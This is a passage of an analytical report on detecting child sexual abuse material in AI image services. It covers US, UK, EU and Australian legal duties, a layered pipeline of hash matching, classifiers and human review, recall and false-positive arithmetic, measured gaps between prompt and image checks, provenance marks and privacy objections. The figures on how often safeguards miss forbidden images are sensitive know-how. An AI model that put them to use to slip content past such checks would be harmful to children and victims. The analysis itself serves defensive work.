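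Checking first reduces the total cost by about 90%, but the company pays five times as much. It therefore has little financial reason to check first, unless it cares about its reputation or its relationship with NCMEC.

The example overstates how certain the legal risk is. The fine applies only to knowing and willful failures to report, so a company that dismisses a flag in good faith after a competent review should be safe. But lawyers may recommend reporting when in doubt, especially since the law doesn't say how certain a company must be. Amazon said it had used a loose threshold to avoid missing anything.

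The burden on investigators is difficult to measure. If analysts spent one minute on each of the 1,093,671 reports that Amazon later retracted, the work would take more than 18,000 hours, or about 11 years for one person. NCMEC probably handled many of them automatically because they contained so little information. The greater danger is delay, since about one report in every 400 is urgent and useless reports make the urgent ones harder to find.

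The same law also makes it legally safe not to scan, because companies have a duty to act only on material they know about. The incentives therefore favour two bad policies, not scanning at all and reporting everything. A fine for excessive reports could lead more companies not to scan. Requiring a minimum amount of information in each report would be safer, as would creating a separate channel for training-data matches, where reports would give a web address instead of a user's details. Congress could also require a person to check each classifier flag, but courts might then no longer treat that check as a private search.

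### Removal under the Take It Down Act

Section 2258A requires companies to report CSAM but sets no deadline for removing it. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 sets one for intimate images published without consent. It covers images of adults and minors, including "digital forgeries", which are realistic sexual images of an identifiable person made with AI or other software. Publishing such an image can be a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison if it shows an adult and three if it shows a minor.

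Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to give people depicted in an image, or someone acting for them, a way to request its removal. A valid request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a statement that the person depicted didn't consent to its publication. The platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces these rules.

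Matching cryptographic hashes may be enough to meet the requirement to remove "identical copies", in which case resized or compressed versions could stay online. No type of hash matching will detect a second fake made from the same school photograph, so the pupil would have to find it and send another request.

The removal rules apply to websites and apps that mainly serve as a forum for users' content, and to sites that regularly publish such images. They cover a social network with a built-in generator, such as X with Grok, but probably not an image generator whose users see only their own pictures. A victim of that generator's misuse would be able to request removal only after the picture appears elsewhere.

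Like the reporting duty, the Act makes it riskier for platforms to do too little than too much. A platform is not liable for removing a lawful picture in good faith, but it may be liable for leaving up an illegal one. The Act also gives the person who posted the picture no formal way to object. This is an acceptable tradeoff for sexual images of children, but a false request could also remove lawful adult images or news photographs. Platforms can reduce the damage by letting users appeal, though the Act doesn't require it.

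### Duties outside the US

| | Must companies scan for CSAM? | How the rules apply to image generators |
|---|---|---|
| US | No | The reporting duty probably applies if the company runs the model |
| UK | Ofcom recommends it for many services | Covered if other users can see the pictures |
| EU | No, but messaging services may | Mostly outside the special rules for messages |
| Australia | Yes, for known CSAM on some services | Standards name generators and model hosts |

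Under the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023, companies must assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate measures against it. Ofcom's codes of practice recommend measures that satisfy these duties, and a company that uses other measures must show that they work. The first codes on child sexual abuse date from March 2025, according to the UK government's *Explanatory memorandum draft amendments to the illegal content codes of practice*. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

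On 16 November 2026, the government put stricter codes before Parliament. Murray (2026) explains in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* that, besides the measure on novel CSAM described earlier, the codes recommend hash matching on more services, including pornography sites where users share content. They also recommend banning users who generate, share or upload CSAM, so a company could ban someone for making an image with AI even if that person never shared it.

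Ofcom is also extending hash matching to intimate images of adults. According to Ofcom's *Draft amendments to illegal content codes of practice* (2026), its May 2026 measure covers services where users can generate, upload or share images. Ofcom recommends using a database such as StopNCII and notes that new laws ban "nudification" tools and require platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours.

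These duties have a gap for standalone generators. The Act's main category is services where one user can encounter content that another user generated, uploaded or shared. A generator that shows pictures only to the user who made them doesn't fit that description, although separate criminal laws on abusive models may still apply.

**European Union.** EU privacy law has protected the confidentiality of online messages since December 2020, so messaging and webmail services need an exception to scan them voluntarily. The first exception lapsed on 3 April 2026 because Parliament and the member states couldn't agree on an extension. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations* reports that Europol's director had warned that this would harm investigations. The Council gave final approval to a new exception on 23 July, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim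 rules to resume voluntary detection*. The new exception lasts until 3 April 2028.

The EU's new exception, *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), addresses several weaknesses of the US system. A person must confirm novel material or suspected grooming before the company reports it. Companies must also publish the number and rate of false positives for each technology, so outsiders may soon have error rates that US companies rarely disclose. The exception doesn't cover end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read.

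The EU and US rules on keeping data conflict slightly. Under EU law, a company that relies on the exception must delete the data within 12 months of identifying the suspected abuse, while US law requires it to keep reported content for a year after sending the report. If a company finds an image in a European user's messages on 1 March and reports it to NCMEC on 8 March, EU law requires it to delete the image a week before US law allows. The EU rules also list the purposes for which companies may keep such data, which include making a hash but not training a classifier.

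An AI company probably doesn't need the exception to scan prompts and outputs, because a conversation with an image generator is not a message between people. The company still has to follow general data protection law. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, companies that host users' content must also act on notices about illegal material and inform the police when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety.

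Negotiators are still working on the permanent law that the European Commission proposed in 2022. As of early December 2026, the main dispute is whether messaging services may continue to scan everyone's unencrypted messages. At least nine governments want to allow scanning for known CSAM, novel CSAM and grooming, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), by the anoni.net community. Parliament wants searches to target specific users, require prior approval and cover only known material. These limits would protect privacy and avoid most false positives, but would miss most newly generated images.

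Encryption is also in dispute again. Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the law, but the Irish government, which leads the talks for the member states, has proposed that the rules on voluntary scanning no longer explicitly protect them. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports that the German Bar Association warns this could allow companies to scan messages on users' devices before encryption. The next negotiating session is due on 8 December. If it fails, the temporary exception remains in force.

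Australia has gone furthest in writing rules specifically for generative AI. Under standards that took effect in December 2024, companies with high-risk generators must test their models and reduce the risk that people use them to produce CSAM. Some services must also detect and remove known CSAM where technically feasible. The standards also cover sites that distribute models.

The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million. In 2025, a British company withdrew its "nudify" services from Australia after a warning from the regulator, and Hugging Face, a large model host, tightened its terms of use. The withdrawal covered only one company's tools, which remained available in other countries. The new terms help only if Hugging Face also checks the models people upload.

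## Putting the parts together

The laws described above mostly let companies decide how to combine hash lists, classifiers and reviewers. The best combination depends on what a service scans, because a hash list can find only known material.

### A complete flow for an image service

Take a company that runs an image generator on its own servers and lets users upload pictures to edit. It could handle each request as follows:

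1. Calculate the upload's cryptographic hash and look for an identical one on the hash lists.
2. If there is none, calculate a perceptual hash and look for a listed hash within the match threshold.
3. If that finds nothing either, run a classifier for novel CSAM on the upload, and a model that judges the picture and the prompt together.
4. If nothing has raised a flag, generate the picture and run an output classifier on it before the user sees it.
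5. Send flagged cases to reviewers.
6. Report confirmed cases to NCMEC and preserve the files.
7. Add the hashes of confirmed CSAM to the company's own block list, and to a shared industry list if it belongs to one.

The fastest and most reliable checks come first. A re-saved copy of a listed photograph would pass step 1 but match at step 2, so it would never reach the generator. A school photograph with a request to undress the pupil would pass both hash checks, but the joint check of picture and prompt should stop it.

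| Result | Immediate action | What a reviewer decides | Report to NCMEC? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash match | Block the upload, pause the account | Whether the file is CSAM | Yes, once confirmed |
| Perceptual hash match | Block the upload | Whether it is the listed picture or a chance match | If confirmed |
| High classifier score on an upload | Block the upload | Whether it shows abuse of a child | If confirmed |
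| High classifier score on an output | Withhold the picture | The same, and what the user asked for | If confirmed |
| Moderate score on an output | Withhold the picture | Nothing, except in random samples and repeated cases | Only if a reviewer confirms it |
| Refused prompt | Generate nothing | Whether the request was serious and a real child may be at risk | Sometimes |

One flag is enough to block a picture, but a person should look at the file before the company reports anyone. Exact matches should go near the front of the review queue, because a match with a verified hash may already give the company the knowledge that triggers its duty to report. According to *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), a progress report in which AI companies describe their own safeguards, OpenAI has people review every flagged image and video, including hash matches, to reduce the burden on police.

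Step 7 turns novel material into known material. The company's own list takes effect at once, while NCMEC's analysts need time to verify the file before they share its hash. Step 7 helps most with uploads, because other people may also have the same file. If the output classifier blocked a generated picture before anyone received it, no copies are circulating and its hash will probably never match anything.

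### How much two detectors find together

Suppose a service flags an item if either the hash check or the classifier does. Let *k* be the share of the CSAM that is known, *h* the hash's recall on known material, and *c* the classifier's recall on all material. The service misses a known image only if both detectors miss it. If their errors are independent, that happens with probability (1 − *h*)(1 − *c*). Only the classifier can find novel images, so

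combined recall = *k* × (1 − (1 − *h*)(1 − *c*)) + (1 − *k*) × *c*

This example uses invented values of *h* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.9. If 95% of the CSAM that users upload is known, combined recall is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.9, or about 0.98. For newly generated outputs, *k* is 0 and combined recall is 0.9, the same as for the classifier alone.

The formula simplifies to *c* + *k* × *h* × (1 − *c*). The last term is the recall that the hash check adds, and it shrinks as the classifier improves. With a classifier that finds only half of the CSAM, the hash check would raise recall on the same uploads from 0.5 to 0.88.

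Even with a good classifier, hash matching makes uploads easier to handle. In the example, it finds 76 of every 100 abuse images, and someone has already judged the original of each one. Reviewers then need to make a fresh judgement on only about 22 of the 98 images found.

### False alarms add up too

A service that acts on either flag also inherits the mistakes of both detectors. If their false positive rates are *f* and *g*, and the mistakes are independent, the combined rate is

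1 − (1 − *f*)(1 − *g*) ≈ *f* + *g*

Suppose the perceptual hash wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless images and the classifier 0.1%. The table shows the results for one million images, of which 100 are CSAM.

| | CSAM found | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads, hash only | 76 | 100 | 43% |
| Uploads, classifier only | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Uploads, either | 98 | 1,100 | 8% |
| Uploads, both must flag | 68 | 0.1 | 99.9% |
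| Outputs, classifier only | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| Outputs, either | 90 | 1,100 | 7.6% |

The perceptual hash check finds eight more abuse images among uploads but also adds 100 false flags. When run on outputs, it adds as many false flags and finds no more abuse images. A company that has already checked the uploads therefore has little reason to run it on outputs, though it might still run an exact hash check there, since that takes almost no computation and produces practically no false flags.

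Requiring both detectors to flag an image before suspending an account would make wrongful suspensions very rare. But the rule would never apply to novel material, so it can't replace human review.

### When detectors miss the same images

The figure of 0.98 assumes that the two detectors' errors are unrelated. As with prompt and output checks, the errors probably overlap somewhat. For example, both detectors might miss a tiny, badly cropped copy of a listed image. Combined recall on uploads could be as low as 0.90 if the errors overlap as much as possible, or as high as 0.995 if they never overlap. A company therefore has to measure the overlap as well as each detector's recall.

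Identical copies are an extreme example. If a classifier misses a new abuse image the first time someone uploads it, it will give the next 20 identical copies the same low score and miss them too. The hash list won't help until a user, a hotline or another company finds the image.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) provides a rare public measurement of the overlap between two safety checks. OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce many kinds of forbidden images, including violent and sexual ones, and an automated grader judged the results. OpenAI then counted how many of the forbidden images its prompt check and its image check would each have caught, both in the normal mode and in a "thinking" mode, where the model reasons before it generates an image.

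| | Normal mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden images generated | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by either | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Expected if errors were independent | 97.1% | 88.0% |

In normal mode, the prompt check caught 60 images that the image check missed. If their errors had been independent, about 20 images would have gotten past both checks, but 27 did. The errors were somewhat correlated, but the second check still provided most of the benefit that the formula predicts.

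Both checks did worse in thinking mode. The thinking model turned many harmful requests into harmless pictures by itself, so it produced far fewer forbidden images, and those that remained were harder to catch. Users would have been about equally safe in either mode, because in each one slightly under 1% of all test images were forbidden and would have got past both checks. A drop in one safeguard's measured recall can therefore result from an improvement in the safeguard before it.

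These results are encouraging for layered checks in general, but they don't include hash matching and aren't specific to CSAM. OpenAI also doesn't say how many harmless requests the checks blocked. If the grader missed some of the same images as the image check, those images weren't counted, and the true recall is lower than reported.

Measured overlap can also help a company estimate what it is missing. Ecologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, mark and release them, and see how many of a second catch carry marks. For two detectors, the same calculation is

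estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

In OpenAI's normal mode, the image check found 598 forbidden images, the prompt check found 529, and 469 were found by both. These counts give an estimate of about 675 forbidden images, close to the grader's count of 685. The estimate implies that about 17 images got past both checks, but 27 did, because the method assumes that the checks' errors are independent. The method is therefore better for estimating a minimum number of missed images than for certifying that few remain. To use it on live uploads, a company would have to run both detectors on every file, even after one has flagged it, and have reviewers confirm the flags. If one of the detectors were a hash check, the estimate would cover only known material.

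### Layered advice and evidence from live services

In its guidance for developers, OpenAI recommends "layered detection appropriate to the service", which may include hash matching, image and video classifiers, text signals, keywords and web address blocking. It advises small developers not to wait until they have every tool. It also recommends limiting how fast users can send requests, which reduces how many attempts a persistent user can make.

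Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* starts earlier, with separating depictions of children from adult sexual content in training data. It then covers input and output checks and the removal of abusive models. It also advises companies not to offer a service in languages in which they cannot protect users. Both documents call for human review. Neither explains how to set the thresholds of several detectors together or how to measure their overlap, though these decisions determine whether a second layer is worth its false alarms.

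Figures from live services show that the layers catch different things. According to Portnoff and Simpson, Google's hash matching found more than 600 instances of apparent CSAM that users uploaded to its generative AI products in 2024, and Anthropic reported 859 uploads to NCMEC in about a year. A classifier that checked only prompts would have missed any upload that came with an innocent request. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* describes users who upload CSAM and ask ChatGPT to describe it in detail, so a company needs upload checks even if its model produces only text.

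Civitai flagged 338,292 prompts as attempts to produce exploitative content and found 191 instances of AI-generated CSAM among its outputs. Those instances suggest that prompt checks alone were not enough. The figures don't show how much got past both the prompt checks and the output detectors, which Civitai itself rates as only 75–80% accurate.

Some companies lacked basic layers of detection when Portnoff and Simpson collected their answers. Invoke, which runs an image-generation service, did not check uploads or outputs for CSAM. It reported knowing of no abusive prompt that its filter had missed, but without checking outputs it had few ways to find out. Mistral, a French AI developer, had stopped using Thorn's hash-matching service and relied on its own classifiers for uploads.

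Thorn's *2025 Impact* reports much larger numbers from its customers. Their software matched 1,458,545 files by hash in 2025, and the classifier flagged another 3.84 million. So 72% of the suspected files came from the classifier, although most of what ordinary platforms report is known material. Some customers may have used another hash-matching tool first, and an unknown share of the classifier's flags was wrong. Without confirmed counts, nobody can tell how much CSAM the classifier added.

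The best evidence would be a count from live traffic of what each layer found, what both found, and what reviewers confirmed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports a more recent test, but only its overall result. Of the adversarial prompts for sexual images, 0.52% led to a forbidden image that the user would have seen, compared with 2.07% for the previous version. The percentages fit one and four images out of about 193 prompts, and OpenAI says the difference is not statistically significant. The prompts covered sexual content in general, so the test can't show how often the service would let CSAM through.

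### Provenance marks as a third signal

Hashes and classifiers help a company decide whether a picture is abusive. Provenance marks help with a different question, whether a generator made it. There are two main kinds:

- **C2PA metadata**, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, are a signed record attached to the file. They can name the program that made the picture and include the prompt and any input images.
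- **Invisible watermarks**, such as Google DeepMind's SynthID, are faint patterns in the picture itself. A detector usually reveals only whether a particular company's tool was involved.

C2PA metadata contain more information than a watermark, but a watermark can survive when a website removes metadata from uploads. OpenAI now uses both C2PA metadata and the SynthID watermark in its image generator. Thorn recommends combining metadata with watermarks and giving hotlines and police access to the detection tools. They need that access if only the generator's developer can read the watermark.

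In *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images*, Singhi, Yadav and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical of both C2PA signatures and watermarks. Any edit invalidates a C2PA signature unless the editing program adds its own signed entry, and they don't expect many programs to do so. Watermarks often fail after screenshots or strong compression. Offenders can also remove or fake marks.

One proposal is a registry where each AI company would store a perceptual hash of every picture it generates, and anyone could check whether a picture has a close match. The hashes would stay encrypted even during the search, because a hash can reveal something about the picture and its prompt. If the registry had no match, a classifier would judge whether the picture looked synthetic. Hash lists usually can't match new pictures, but this one would include each picture as soon as it was generated.

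A very large registry would produce accidental matches, as a large list of abuse images does. Singhi and colleagues use 96-bit hashes and treat the bits as independent coin tosses. On that assumption, if at least 80 bits must agree, two unrelated pictures match about once in 100 billion comparisons. With a billion pictures in the registry, about 1% of ordinary photographs would match something by accident. The real rate could be much higher for faces, as it was for Apple's NeuralHash, which also has 96 bits. A false match could label a photograph of real abuse as synthetic. A registry would also miss everything that people generate on their own computers.

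A mark is much more informative when it is present than when it is absent. Suppose half of 1,000 flagged pictures are synthetic, 60% of the synthetic ones have a readable mark, and photographs almost never do. Then nearly all of the 300 marked pictures are synthetic. Of the 700 unmarked pictures, 200 are also synthetic, so a missing mark only lowers the probability that a picture is synthetic from 50% to 29%.

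A picture with a genuine AI mark may still show a real victim, because it could be an altered photograph of real abuse. C2PA metadata can be especially useful here if it identifies the original picture.

### What carries over to other harms

Thorn suggests that companies consider the same safeguards for terrorism, disinformation and intimate images of adults. How much of the system carries over depends mainly on *k*, the recall formula's term for the share of the harm that comes from items already on a list.

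| Harm | What recurs | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate images shared without consent | The same photographs and videos | Whether the person agreed |
| Terrorist content | Propaganda videos and manifestos | Whether a post promotes the item or reports on it |
| Fraud | Web addresses, phone numbers, bank accounts | New messages and stories |
| Dangerous instructions | A few well-known documents | Whether an answer gives real help |

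Hash lists suit intimate images shared without consent, because the damage often comes from one picture that spreads from site to site. They may matter even more here than for CSAM, since a classifier can recognise nudity but can't detect whether the person consented. When the person depicted submits the hash, as with StopNCII, the submission shows that they don't consent. A new fake has a new hash that won't be on the list, so generators still need to refuse requests to undress real people.

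Terrorist propaganda also circulates as copies of the same files, which is why GIFCT's members share hashes of it. Context matters more here than it does for CSAM, so more matches need a person to review the whole post.

Fraudsters can use a language model to reword a message as often as they like with little effort, so a list of known scam texts would soon be out of date. If 5% of the scam messages were on a list and the detectors had the same recall as in the earlier example, the list would raise combined recall only from 0.90 to 0.904. Lists work better for the parts of a fraud that are harder to change. Sexton notes that web browsers already check addresses against lists of phishing sites, and that antivirus programs look for the signatures of known malicious files.

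Lists are almost useless against dangerous instructions, because the same procedure can appear in any wording or language, or as a diagram. OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT Images 2.0 could produce pictures, such as infographics, that help a novice make biological toxins. An expert judged that a few of the pictures might. OpenAI therefore has a reasoning model check all inputs and outputs against a written policy, and its staff and other models look for patterns of misuse afterwards.

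Lists are less useful for fraud and dangerous instructions than for CSAM, but developers can measure their classifiers' recall on these harms much more easily. OpenAI assembled 772 images to test its biological safeguard, and a company can write thousands of scam messages to train and test a classifier. An American company can't lawfully do the same with CSAM.

### The privacy objection

Every layer in this flow examines material mostly from people who have done nothing wrong. Critics object most strongly to scanning private messages. Breyer (2026) reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy researchers signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning shortly before EU governments were due to vote on their negotiating position on 2 December 2026. Breyer campaigns against the plans. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat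 will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that the European Parliament's proposal to limit scanning to specific users would also require a judge's permission.

Sexton replies that hash matching only checks whether a file is on a list. This is a good answer for exact matching with a carefully audited list. It is weaker for perceptual hashes, which sometimes match innocent pictures, and it doesn't apply to classifiers, which have to analyse the content of every picture.

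The difference matters because CSAM is rare. Thorn's customers processed about 1.1 trillion files in the first half of 2026 and found 1.4 million suspected CSAM files, or one in 784,000, according to Thorn's *2026 mid-year update* (2026). If CSAM were equally rare among one billion private pictures, a classifier with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would find about 1,150 abuse images and wrongly flag a million harmless ones. Some of those would be family or intimate photographs that strangers would then look at.

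Searching only suspects' messages would avoid nearly all of these mistakes. But a hash match is often the first reason to suspect someone, so requiring suspicion beforehand would leave many offenders undetected. A reasonable compromise would allow hash matching for everyone who uses an unencrypted service and reserve classifiers for accounts with some other sign of abuse. It would still miss a first-time offender who shares only new material, which is a serious drawback because that material may show a child nobody has identified yet.

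Supporters of wider scanning give this as their main reason for including novel material and grooming. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that a coalition of child-rights groups wants a permanent legal basis for detecting every form of child sexual abuse. It also cites a critic who points out that the European Commission's own assessment does not clearly answer whether mass scanning is proportionate. Both sides would benefit from the false positive figures that the EU's temporary rules now require companies to publish.

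The dispute is sharper for end-to-end encrypted messages, which a company could scan only on users' devices. In 2021, cryptography and security researchers argued that such scanning amounts in practice to bulk interception. Even a perfectly accurate hash list would not remove their concern, because someone could later change it.

The objection is weaker for image generators, because the company must already receive and process a user's prompt to produce the picture. However, people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else. They lose more privacy when an employee reads the conversation, or when the company stores it for a year, than when software refuses a request. A company can limit that loss by letting software block doubtful pictures without keeping a record for reviewers, and by letting employees read private conversations only when the evidence is strong or a child may be in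 danger.
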